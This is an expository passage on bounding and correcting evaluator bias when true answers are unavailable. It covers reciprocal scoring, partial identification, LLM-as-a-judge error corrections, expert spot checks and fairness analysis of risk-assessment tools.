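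*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward good forecasts when nobody can check the answer. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and the closest predictions earn the largest prizes. Someone who expects the other group to research a question carefully has a reason to do the same.

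Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if they all give the same number. A lazy guess gives 0, a quick search gives 100 million and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three submit 0, they win, and none gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the tournament always does the serious modelling, and all three expect such modelling to produce the same number, they can win only by submitting 500 million.

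Careful work can still lead everyone to the same wrong number. Suppose the true figure is 900 million, but the standard model gives 500 million because it leaves out engineered viruses. Anna notices the omission but expects the others haven't. She has the best chance of a prize if she submits 500 million, so the scoring discourages her from revealing the error. The "surprisingly popular" method also asks people to predict each other's answers, but uses those predictions to look for cases where the majority is wrong.

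Karger and colleagues discuss this incentive, and rely on experienced forecasters to keep shared biases small. They also recommend large teams that share information. If 50 people on the other team each have an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people who learned from the same textbooks don't find facts independently, and a larger team won't find a fact that nobody has looked for.

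In a randomised experiment on questions with known outcomes, people who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes themselves, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. Karger and colleagues then had experienced forecasters use the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast well, but it doesn't show that forecasters share few errors about the distant future, because their good records come from questions that were answered much sooner.

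### What time adds

Waiting helps most with checking long-range forecasts. If someone saves an LLM judge's forecasts today, researchers in 2060 can compare them with what has happened by then to measure their average bias. They can also check whether early indicators such as test scores predicted the later outcomes. The results can help people decide how far to trust similar forecasts.

Evidence about research quality can accumulate over time if someone carries out the work, but a proposal that nobody tries will stay as hard to judge as it is now. For published papers, both successful and failed replications are evidence about the claims. Citation growth is weaker evidence because it also reflects fashion and visibility.

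Time doesn't settle moral questions in the same way. New arguments may persuade people, and a later survey can measure their views. Suppose that by 2060 parents' rating of reading a teenager's messages has fallen from 55 to 30, the judge's rating in 2026. Someone who believes in moral facts could not tell from this whether the judge had been right all along or parents had adopted its mistake, perhaps after years of asking chatbots for advice.

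## What follows if the bias is assumed to stay below a maximum?

Even if we can't measure an evaluator's bias, we can assume that it stays below some maximum and use a proposal's score to infer a range of possible qualities. With scores for a whole pool, we may also be able to conclude under this assumption that some proposals are better than others.

Econometricians call this approach partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, contrasts it with the common practice of adding assumptions until the data give a single answer. Manski recommends starting with assumptions weak enough for most people to accept, reporting every answer they leave possible, then showing how much each stronger assumption would narrow the range. This is because conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger, which Manski calls the Law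 of Decreasing Credibility.

### From scores to ranges

Suppose a judge has scored each proposal often enough for the noise to average out. Proposal i then has a mean score m_i = q_i + b_i. Suppose also that no bias is larger than B, so every b_i lies between −B and B. Four conclusions follow:

1. The quality of i is m_i − b_i, so it lies within B of the mean score. The average quality of any group of proposals also lies within B of the group's average score, because the average of several biases can't be larger than the largest of them.
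2. The difference in quality between i and j is (m_i − m_j) − (b_i − b_j). The two biases differ by at most 2B, which happens if the judge overrates one proposal by B and underrates the other by B. So i is certainly better than j only if it scores more than 2B higher.
3. A proposal could be the best if no other is certainly better. The possible winners are therefore all the proposals within 2B of the top score.
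4. If the top scorer isn't the best, the best proposal scored no higher than it did. Any advantage in quality must then come from the difference between the two biases, so the top scorer falls short of the best by at most 2B.

More scoring can't improve on these limits, because every set of biases between −B and B fits the mean scores exactly.

Suppose the judge scores five proposals out of 10, and that B is 0.5.

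| Proposal | Mean score | Possible quality |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.1 | 7.6 to 8.6 |
| Second | 7.8 | 7.3 to 8.3 |
| Third | 7.0 | 6.5 to 7.5 |
| Fourth | 6.2 | 5.7 to 6.7 |
| Fifth | 5.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 |

Either of the first two proposals could be the best. If the judge overrates the first by 0.5 and underrates the second by 0.5, their true qualities are 7.6 and 8.3. The third can't be the best, because its quality is at most 7.5 and the first proposal's is at least 7.6. Any two neighbours in the ranking could be in the wrong order, but the scores determine the order of the other six pairs. The first proposal's quality is at most 0.7 below the best, which is 2B minus its 0.3 lead in score. A search that adds more high-scoring proposals would usually leave more that could be the best.

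The *breakdown value* of a conclusion is the smallest maximum bias at which it no longer follows. For a comparison between two proposals, it is half the gap between their scores. The claim that the first proposal is the best has a breakdown value of 0.15, because with that maximum bias the second could be equally good. The claim that the first is better than the third has a breakdown value of 0.55, and the claim that it is better than the fifth has a breakdown value of 1.3.

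A funder who can pay for only one proposal still has to choose. One rule Manski favours is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. The first proposal could be up to 0.7 points lower in quality than the second, and the second could be up to 1.3 points lower than the first, so under this rule the funder should still choose the first.

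Another rule is to choose the proposal with the highest guaranteed quality. The two rules can lead to different choices if the maximum bias isn't the same for every proposal. If it is 1.0 for the first and 0.2 for the others, the second has the higher guaranteed quality, 7.6 compared with 7.1. But the first is still the minimax regret choice, because it could be at most 0.9 worse than the best proposal, while the second could be 1.5 worse.

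### When the biases are related

A bias that every proposal shares doesn't affect their order, so a comparison depends only on how much the biases of two proposals can differ. If they differ by at most D, a gap in scores larger than D shows that the higher-scoring proposal is better, and the top scorer is at most D worse than the best proposal. If each bias is at most B in size, D is at most 2B, but it may be much smaller.

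Suppose a generous judge adds about 2 points to each of the five proposals, and the bonus never varies by more than 0.2 between them. B would have to be about 2, which leaves all five proposals as possible winners. But D would be only 0.2, which is less than the first proposal's lead of 0.3, so the first must be the best. We still can't use D to work out how good the first proposal is, because the shared bonus cancels only when we compare proposals.

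Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive a bound of this kind for world models, which are learned simulators. A developer can run many policies (programs that control a robot, for instance) in the simulator and compare their predicted rewards. The simulator is then the evaluator, and its prediction errors are its biases. Ariq and Ahmad show that a constant error at every step cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. They also show that the policy with the highest predicted reward falls short of the best policy by at most the difference between the simulator's errors on the two policies.

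They could measure how much of the error cancelled because they also ran the policies in the environment that the simulator imitates. They tested 45 policies on each of two tasks, making a virtual cheetah run and making a virtual figure walk. In the cheetah task, the error in comparing two policies from the same training run was 67% as large as their separate errors combined. In the walking task, it was 11% as large.

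Similar items had similar biases in only one of the two tasks. In the walking task, the simulator put 4.4% of pairs from the same training run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs whose training began from different random starting points. In the cheetah task, errors cancelled slightly less for policies from the same run than for the others. The assumption that a judge is equally biased towards all soil-chemistry proposals therefore needs evidence too.

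Knowing the direction of the bias also helps. If the judge may overrate a proposal by up to B but never underrates one, its biases on two proposals can differ by at most B instead of 2B. With a B of 0.5, only the order of the first and second proposals then remains uncertain.

A more detailed assumption is that the bias acts only through a presentation feature x, such as length. The bias of an item is then cx. If c lies between −C and C, then i is certainly better than j when

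m_i − m_j > C|x_i − x_j|

Ranking two proposals of the same length requires no margin. In the earlier example of four proposals, the better long one scored 1 point higher than the better short one, so it is certainly better if C is below 1. But this conclusion fails if the judge also responds to something else, such as a confident tone.

Using several evaluators can narrow the range further if each has its own assumed maximum bias. Manski gives a medical example in which patients' chance of survival is between 0.4 and 0.7 based on one clinician's records, between 0.2 and 0.6 based on a second's, and between 0.5 and 1 based on a third's. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range is the narrowest, but it doesn't affect the result because the second sets the upper limit and the third sets the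 lower one.

The same method works for judges. Suppose one judge's scores for a proposal average 72 with a bias of at most 15, and another's average 55 with a bias of at most 8. If both are meant to measure the same quality, that quality lies between 57 and 63.

### Judges that only approve or reject

Some judges give no score and simply approve or reject each proposal. Suppose a judge approves a share p of the proposals. Let π be the share that are truly good, f the share of bad proposals that the judge approves, and g the share of good ones that it rejects. Then

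p = π(1 − g) + (1 − π)f

so

π = (p − f)/(1 − f − g)

If neither error rate is above ε, then π is smallest when the judge approves as many bad proposals as possible and rejects no good ones (f = ε and g = 0). It is largest in the opposite case. So for any p between ε and 1 − ε,

(p − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ π ≤ p/(1 − ε)

Suppose the judge approves 70% of a thousand proposals and neither error rate is above 10%. Then the true share of good proposals is between 66.7% and 77.8%. At the lower end, the judge approves all 667 good proposals and 33 of the 333 bad ones. At the upper end, it approves 700 of the 778 good ones and none of the bad ones.

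The bounds are less reassuring when the judge approves very few proposals. If it approves 12% and ε is still 10%, the true share of good proposals is between 2% and 13%. In the worst case, only 22 of the thousand are good, and the judge approves all of them along with 98 bad ones. More than 80% of approved proposals would then be bad, even though the judge is right about at least 90% of the good proposals and 90% of the bad ones.

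We can use the same bounds to compare two AI models whose answers a judge has approved or rejected. If the judge's error rates can differ between the models but never exceed ε, the first model certainly has more good answers when its approval rate is more than ε above the second's. Vossler and colleagues found that if the error rates are the same for both models, any difference in approval rates is enough to show which model has more good answers.

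### Arrests as a stand-in for offences

American courts use risk-assessment tools to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody observes every crime, so researchers usually check the predictions against new arrests. But if police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same offence, arrests understate reoffending by white defendants more than by black defendants. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how large this bias would have to be to overturn findings about racial fairness. To simplify the analysis, they assumed that police make no false arrests and that arrests accurately record reoffending by black defendants. The remaining unknown, α, is the share of white defendants who reoffend without an arrest.

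One example is COMPAS, a tool that the news organisation ProPublica investigated in 2016. COMPAS seems well calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score have similar rearrest rates. An α of 0.04 could overturn that finding, depending on the scores of the white reoffenders whom police missed, and an α of 0.07 could overturn it whatever those scores were. In a different statistical test, 20 missed reoffenders would be enough if they all scored 8 out of 10, or 30 if no more than 10% of the reoffenders at any score could be missing from the records.

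The accuracy of COMPAS is also uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues measured it by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend, which would be 0.5 if scores were assigned at random. Based on arrests, this chance is about 0.69 for white defendants. It could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 if α is 0.05, and from 0.51 to 0.84 if α is 0.12, the level at which white and black defendants would reoffend equally often.

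A small bias could also explain an apparent unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built another tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. An α of 0.03 could account for the whole discrepancy. In the second test, this would require 1,001 missed reoffenders among 31,607 white offenders, or 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended.

These are worst cases, and many of them require the missed reoffenders to be the people with the highest or the lowest scores, which Fogliato and colleagues accept may be unlikely. The arrest data alone can't rule out this possibility, but other evidence might, such as surveys that ask people about their own offences.

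Fogliato and colleagues' method resembles one from research on cause and effect, where people often report how strong a hidden bias would have to be to cancel a result. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* describes a recent medical use. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) extended Fogliato and colleagues' analysis to 14 standard datasets and three kinds of bias. Realistic amounts of bias often made the bounds too wide to be useful. The most robust measure compares only how often a tool gives each group a favourable prediction, regardless of whether those predictions are correct.

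### Limits on classifiers and LLM judges

Developers sometimes have no correct labels for training or testing a classifier, so they train it on unreliable ones, such as those from keyword rules. Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023) calculate bounds on such a classifier's accuracy in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*. They first fit a *label model*, which is similar to a latent class model and estimates how often each combination of unreliable labels occurs with each correct label.

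Suppose 100 comments have the same combination of weak labels. The label model estimates that 70 are spam, and the classifier classifies 60 as spam. If all 60 are spam, the classifier is also right about the 30 harmless comments, so its accuracy is 90%. If the 60 include all 30 harmless comments, it is right only about the other 30, so its accuracy is 30%. The method combines these ranges across all the combinations of weak labels.

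For a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, the bounds were 42% and 90%, and the true accuracy was 76%. For another dataset with nine categories, the bounds were 36% and 70%, and the true accuracy was 56%. Both ranges contained the true accuracy, but they were wide. If the label model's estimates are wrong, the bounds can also shift by up to a fixed multiple of the error. This method therefore relies on a model of how the labels go wrong instead of an assumed maximum bias.

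In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's answers fail, using another LLM as the judge. They set limits on the judge's error rates from a small set of human-labelled answers. Within those limits, they find the failure rate that best fits the labels and the judge's verdicts. Setting limits reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9% compared with methods that set none. The reduction reached about 30% when the limits varied with the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

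Wrong limits can cause lasting errors. Shen and colleagues prove this for a simpler case, in which someone assumes exact values for the judge's error rates. If the values are wrong, more data reduces the random error in the estimated failure rate but not the bias, and with enough data a method without the assumption does better. Mistakes about false alarms matter most when failures are rare. If 5% of answers fail, a small mistake in the assumed rate of false alarms distorts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed share of failures that the judge catches.

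Shen and colleagues use two ranges, each with a 75% probability of containing the true rate given the human labels, so the limits in this method are not strict maxima. The probability that both ranges contain their true rates is only about 56%. These ranges are reasonable for reducing the average error of an estimate, but not for guaranteeing that one item is better than another.

### Is the maximum any easier to know than the bias?

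The main objection to all these bounds is that B, like the bias itself, can't be verified. We can't tell from a judge's scores whether it overrates a proposal by 12 points, or whether it ever overrates one by more than 15.

Scores can sometimes show that an assumed maximum bias, B, is too small. If adding empty sentences to a proposal raises its score by 11 points, the judge's bias is at least 5.5 points on one of the two versions, so a B of 5 is wrong. Two judges' scores for the same proposal can also show that B is too small if they are far enough apart. But no test of this kind can show that B is large enough, because the judge may have a larger bias that nobody has tested for.

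Average effects are an especially poor guide to a maximum. Feuer and colleagues measured how sensitive judges are to several kinds of influence. They considered using the largest sensitivity, but in their experiments they used the root mean square, which can be much smaller. For example, the root mean square of 1, 1 and 5 is 3.

The objection applies equally to anyone who uses the ranking without mentioning B. Someone who calls the first of the five proposals the best assumes that the judge doesn't overrate it, relative to the second, by 0.3 points or more. That assumption can't be verified either, and readers are less likely to notice it.

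An author can avoid choosing a B by reporting the breakdown value, saying for example that the first proposal is better than the third unless the judge's bias can reach 0.55. Readers still need to judge whether a bias of 0.55 is plausible. The breakdown value also depends on what form the bias can take. If the judge can overrate proposals but never underrates them, it doubles to 1.1.

A second reply is to show the results for a range of maximum biases. For the five proposals, they are:

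| Maximum bias B | Possible winners | Largest possible shortfall of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2.7 |

Manski and Pepper took this approach in *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, which studies American laws that allow people to carry guns. They assumed limits on how much crime rates could vary between places or over time for reasons other than the laws, and tried different limits. Under some assumptions, the data didn't show whether the laws increased or decreased crime, while under others, the data showed that the laws increased some types of crime and decreased others. Manski and Pepper think this range of results is more useful than a single estimate because it shows how much each conclusion depends on the assumptions.

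People who disagree about the right B will still disagree about which row of the table to use. Every row also assumes that the noise has averaged out and that the same maximum applies to all five proposals. The rows that most people find believable may not support any conclusion. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski responds that researchers who get a wide range should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like.

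The third reply is to borrow a maximum from similar tasks with known answers. The result then depends on which tasks or judges count as similar. Xu and colleagues fitted the length weight c for 15 LLM judges, using answers about the Moon whose quality was known, and got values from −0.98 to 1.78. Someone who set C at 1.8 to cover all 15 could not conclude that the better long proposal in the earlier example beats the better short one. But nine of the judges, most of them frontier models, had values between −0.50 and 0.63. Someone who thought their judge resembled those nine could set C at 0.65 and reach that conclusion. Xu and colleagues warn that the fitted values are suitable for comparing judges, not as absolute measurements.

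Even if new tasks perfectly match old ones, the judge's bias on them could exceed the largest bias found so far. Suppose laboratories have tried 50 earlier proposals, and the judge's largest bias on any of them was 0.4. If the new proposals are just like the old ones, each has a 1 in 51 chance of a larger bias. Among a thousand new proposals, about 20 would have a bias above 0.4, and some of those could rank near the top because the judge overrates them.

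The new proposals may also differ from the old ones, for instance if people wrote the old ones and an AI model wrote the new ones. In the experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, reviewers overrated untested AI ideas by an average of about 1.35 points more than untested human ideas on a ten-point scale. A maximum based on human ideas could have left out this difference, which is larger than the 1.1-point gap between the first and third proposals.

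The tasks with known answers that are most similar to forecasts about 2060 are forecasts over much shorter periods. There may be no such tasks for moral questions, unless a survey counts as the answer.

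## What do expert spot checks establish?

An expert spot check measures the gap between the expert's scores and the judge's on some of the same proposals. This measurement can replace a guess about the judge's bias, but the gap equals that bias only if the expert has none.

As before, let the judge's average score for proposal i be m_i = q_i + b_i. Let the expert's be h_i = q_i + β_i, where β_i is the expert's own bias. Subtracting one from the other removes the quality:

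m_i − h_i = b_i − β_i

Averaged over a random sample, this difference estimates b − β, where letters without a subscript are averages over the whole pool. Subtracting the estimate from the judge's average score gives

(q + b) − (b − β) = q + β

The judge's bias is gone, but the expert's has taken its place.

Suppose the judge's scores for the thousand proposals average 62. Experts score a random 50 of them, and their scores average 9 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected average is 53. If the experts themselves overrate proposals by 4 points, the true average is 49 and the judge's bias is 13. If the experts scored all thousand, their scores would still average about 53.

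A spot check therefore replaces an assumption about the judge with an assumption about the expert. If the experts' average bias is at most 5 points in either direction, the pool's average quality is between 48 and 58, apart from sampling error. This is progress if we have better reasons to trust the experts than the judge, but sometimes we don't. For instance, the expert reviewers in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's experiment overrated untested AI ideas relative to human ones. Those reviewers would have found nothing wrong with a judge that made the same mistake.

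The same problem affects yes-or-no verdicts. If the expert is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect judge will seem to be wrong 10% of the time, and a judge that makes exactly the expert's mistakes will seem perfect. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, describe how to adjust a medical test's measured accuracy for errors in the reference standard. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar adjustment for LLM judges. It requires the expert's error rates and assumes that, among items with the same true answer, the judge's errors are independent of the expert's. But measuring the expert's error rates requires ground truth, which doesn't exist here.

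### Correcting verdicts and scores

When a judge only approves or rejects, experts can label a sample to estimate its two error rates, f (the share of bad proposals it approves) and g (the share of good ones it rejects). With the judge's approval rate p, we can then use the earlier formula for the true share of good proposals:

π = (p − f)/(1 − f − g)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They write it in terms of sensitivity (1 − g) and specificity (1 − f), and treat human evaluation as the ground truth.

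In their example, a judge approves 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. Its approval rate overstates the share of good answers when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%. If such a judge approves 600 of the thousand proposals, the corrected share of good ones is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%. If the error rates were estimated from 100 good and 100 bad proposals labeled by experts, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 60%. Having the judge read a million more proposals would only narrow it to about 41% to 59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert labels.

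For numerical scores, the usual method is *prediction-powered inference*. It takes the judge's average score on the unchecked items and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the checked ones, as in the example where 62 became 53. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the variance of the result as

Var(m)/N + Var(h − m)/n

where N is the number of items that only the judge scored and n is the number of expert checks. N is usually large, so the precision depends mainly on the second term. If the differences between experts and judge have a standard deviation of 10 points, 50 checks give a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 95% interval around 53 is roughly 50 to 56. Halving its width would take four times as many checks.

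Suppose the experts' own scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging their 50 scores alone would give a standard error of 2.1, so including the judge's scores reduces the error here. Including them can increase the error if the judge is erratic enough. A refined version of the method therefore gives the judge's scores an adjustable weight, which falls to zero when they carry no information about the experts' scores.

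The two corrections fail in different circumstances. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that prediction-powered inference is right on average for any number of checks if the checked items come from the same population as the rest. Rogan and Gladen's correction still works when the checked sample has an unusual share of good items, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in that sample as in the other items.

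### How much a clean sample rules out

When the question is only whether failures are rare, expert spot checks can put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose experts check n random proposals that the judge approved and find no fatal flaws. If a share r of all approved proposals has such flaws, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The limit is about 10% after 30 clean checks and about 1% after 300.

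The rule assumes that experts notice every fatal flaw. If they miss half of them at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they never notice a certain kind of flaw, no number of clean checks limits how common it is.

Adding an LLM judge to a small number of expert checks doesn't always help. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. The test uses a few human labels to measure the judge's error rates, then applies the judge to many more answers. Suppose experts label 100 answers and find five failures, and the judge flags four of those five and about 10% of the rest. The test would then certify a failure rate below 5% only if the judge flagged fewer than about 8.4% of 10,000 new answers. Even a model that never failed would probably not pass, because the judge flags about 10% of acceptable answers. Without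 a judge, 60 expert checks that found no failures would be enough to certify the same limit. Feng and colleagues find that their test outperforms human checks alone only when the judge is accurate enough.

### What a few trusted labels can do

When the experts are right, a few labels can settle questions that a panel's votes leave open. For example, the estimated accuracy of the melioidosis tests depended on how the statistician assumed the tests' errors were related. To address this problem, Albert and Dodd proposed in 2008 that doctors verify some patients with a reliable test and that the statistician fit the model to all patients, verified or not. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, verifying even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence between errors.

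Albert and Dodd's simulations gave all six tests the same accuracy. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, let accuracy vary between tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. They concluded that partial verification is necessary where few people are infected, because the models fit poorly there. Schistosomiasis has no agreed reference test, so they assumed that a test for parasite DNA in urine will eventually become one.

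Xu and colleagues used trusted labels only to decide whether to correct a judge for length. They collected trusted verdicts on a few pairs of answers, called anchors, and applied the correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one did. For each number of anchors they tested, they drew 100 sets of anchors for each of 60 pools of answers, which gave 6,000 decisions.

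| Anchors | Useful corrections allowed | Harmful corrections allowed | Upper limit on share of pools with a harmful correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions | 11.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 6.0% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 6.0% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 6.0% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 6.0% |

The limit stays at 6% because decisions about the same pool are related, so there are only 60 independent cases. The 3/n rule would give 5%, but Xu and colleagues used a slightly stricter confidence level.

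A test that rejected every correction would also do no harm, so the share of useful corrections it accepts matters too. In pools where correction was useful, the cheap judges found 76% of the best answers when the test used 40 anchors, and 85% when the correction was always on. Forty labels from a strong LLM judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's entire evaluation of a pool, though the labels can be reused. But if the strong judge also scores long answers too highly, its labels will tend to match the uncorrected ranking better, and the test may reject a needed correction.

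### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how far an LLM judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed to estimate how often a model's answers are right. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, an unbiased estimate needs at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge, however many verdicts the judge gives.

The proof depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The best method of combining expert labels with these verdicts makes each label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. For a judge of this kind, ρ² can't exceed one half, so each label is worth at most two.

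Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Half of its flags are then mistaken, and an expert has to determine which. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels (ρ²) is 0.44, so combining the verdicts with 100 expert labels gives an estimate at most as precise as 180 expert labels would give alone.

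Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible gain on two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. If a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's errors could make each label worth up to eight labels. Such judges are plausible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. That is true of many calculations, but it is doubtful for research proposals.

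A judge can agree with experts at a high rate and still be unsafe to use without correction. If it agrees with the correct labels on 95% of a model's answers, its estimate of the model's accuracy could be up to 5 points too high or too low. The error could go in opposite directions for two models, so the judge is only guaranteed to rank them correctly if they are more than 10 points apart.

### Calibration that doesn't transfer

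Another way to save labels is to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models. James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how this can reverse a comparison. If both models have the same error rates f and g, the corrected gap between them is the gap in approval rates divided by 1 − f − g. Dividing restores a real difference that the judge's errors have shrunk, but it also enlarges the false difference that appears when the judge is more lenient towards one model.

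Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate, but both judges in the study rated it lower.

| Gemma's lead in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 13.7 |

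The 95% intervals for the raw and shared-rate estimates were entirely below zero, so the results looked conclusive. For Mistral Large, 1 − f − g was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it was hardly better than guessing. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives the reported figure of about −33. Separate labels for each model gave the right direction but a lead about three times too large.

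Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using the same rates for all of them, and making weaker claims if the rates differ. This check isn't fully reliable. On mathematics questions, the difference in error rates was not statistically significant and the two models were practically tied. But the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Error rates that experts measure on human-written proposals may likewise be wrong for AI-written ones.

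### Correcting an average doesn't correct a ranking

Subtracting 9 points from every proposal's score leaves their order unchanged. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found a similar limit with a more sophisticated method. Seven language models judged 250 answers ten times each, under three prompts. Zhang and Martinez then fitted a latent class model that allows repeated verdicts on the same answer to be related, both with some of the correct labels and with none.

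In three cases the judges could barely tell good answers from bad ones, with 1 − f − g at about 0.16. Labelling 5% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of good answers from 28.6 percentage points to 3.0. But the chance that the model ranked a random good answer above a random bad one fell from 65% to 52%, because with so few labels the model sometimes ranked the answers in reverse. Even with half of the answers labelled, this chance only returned to 65% for the other half, because a label for one answer couldn't supply information missing from the verdicts on another.

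The improvement in the estimated share also somewhat overstates how much spot checks help. Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers so that the share of good ones was close to the share in the whole sample, which partly reveals the value being estimated. They acknowledge that labelling randomly chosen answers would help less.

Expert labels can improve a ranking if they show that the judge's error depends on a visible feature, such as length. Suppose the judge scores long proposals 14 points higher than the experts do on average, and short ones 4 points higher. Taking 10 points off every long proposal would then bring the ranking closer to the experts'. A correction fitted to gold labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement on the LLMBar pairs in this way. But if the experts give long proposals 3 undeserved points, the judge's actual length bonus is 13 points. The correction removes only 10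 of them, so the corrected ranking still favors long proposals by 3.

### Which items to check

A random sample is the right choice for estimating an average over the pool, but it provides little information about the few items at the top. If experts check 50 of the thousand proposals at random, there is about a 60% chance that they check none of the ten highest-scoring ones. They can also miss a rare but large bias. Suppose the judge overrates 20 of the thousand by 30 points and scores the rest correctly. Its average bias is only 0.6 points, and there is about a 36% chance that the experts check none of the 20, even though those 20 could take most of the top places.

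Someone choosing one proposal should therefore have experts check those that could plausibly be the best. The experts' scores can then replace the judge's for those proposals, and the choice among them depends on how much the experts' biases differ between proposals.

Checking only the proposals a judge approved gives no information about the good ones it rejected. Suppose the judge approves 100 of 1,000 proposals, and experts find that 70 of those are good. If 45 of the 900 rejected proposals are also good, the judge approved 61% of all the good ones. If 180 are, it approved 28%. The expert checks would give the same result in both cases.

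Medical researchers call this problem partial verification. It arises when only some of the patients who take a new test also receive the reference test, often because doctors have less reason to order it after a negative result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the bias this can cause. If doctors verify mostly positive results, they will find few of the cases the new test missed, so the test will seem to detect a larger share of cases than it does.

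The remedy is to check some items from each group and weight each one by the number of items it represents. Suppose experts check 30 of the 100 approved proposals and find 21 good ones, then check 30 of the 900 rejected proposals and find 3. Each approved proposal in the sample represents 3.3 proposals, and each rejected one represents 30. This gives an estimate of 70 good proposals among the approved and 90 among the rejected, so the judge approved about 44% of the good ones. The estimate of 90 is very uncertain, since finding 3 out of 30 is compatible with anything from about 19 to 239 good proposals among the rejected.

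### Keeping the expert independent

An expert who sees that the judge gave a proposal 91 may score it higher than they otherwise would. If experts move a third of the way from their own score towards the judge's, a real difference of 12 points will look like 8. The check will then underestimate the judge's bias relative to the experts, and more checks of the same kind won't correct this.

Experts should therefore score items without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 hospital study, three senior specialists set the reference diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. When they disagreed, a wider group of doctors decided. The specialists agreed closely on the main diagnosis (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), though doctors with the same training could also share mistakes.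 Checking a mix of high-scoring and low-scoring proposals would also help, so that an expert can't infer the judge's verdict from the request for a check.

Spot checks can also motivate evaluators to work carefully. Like reciprocal scoring, *peer prediction* methods reward people according to how their reports compare with other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied such rewards for students who grade each other's essays. Students can agree with each other without reading the essays by grading only on length and formatting. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest, careful grading always earns everyone the highest reward.

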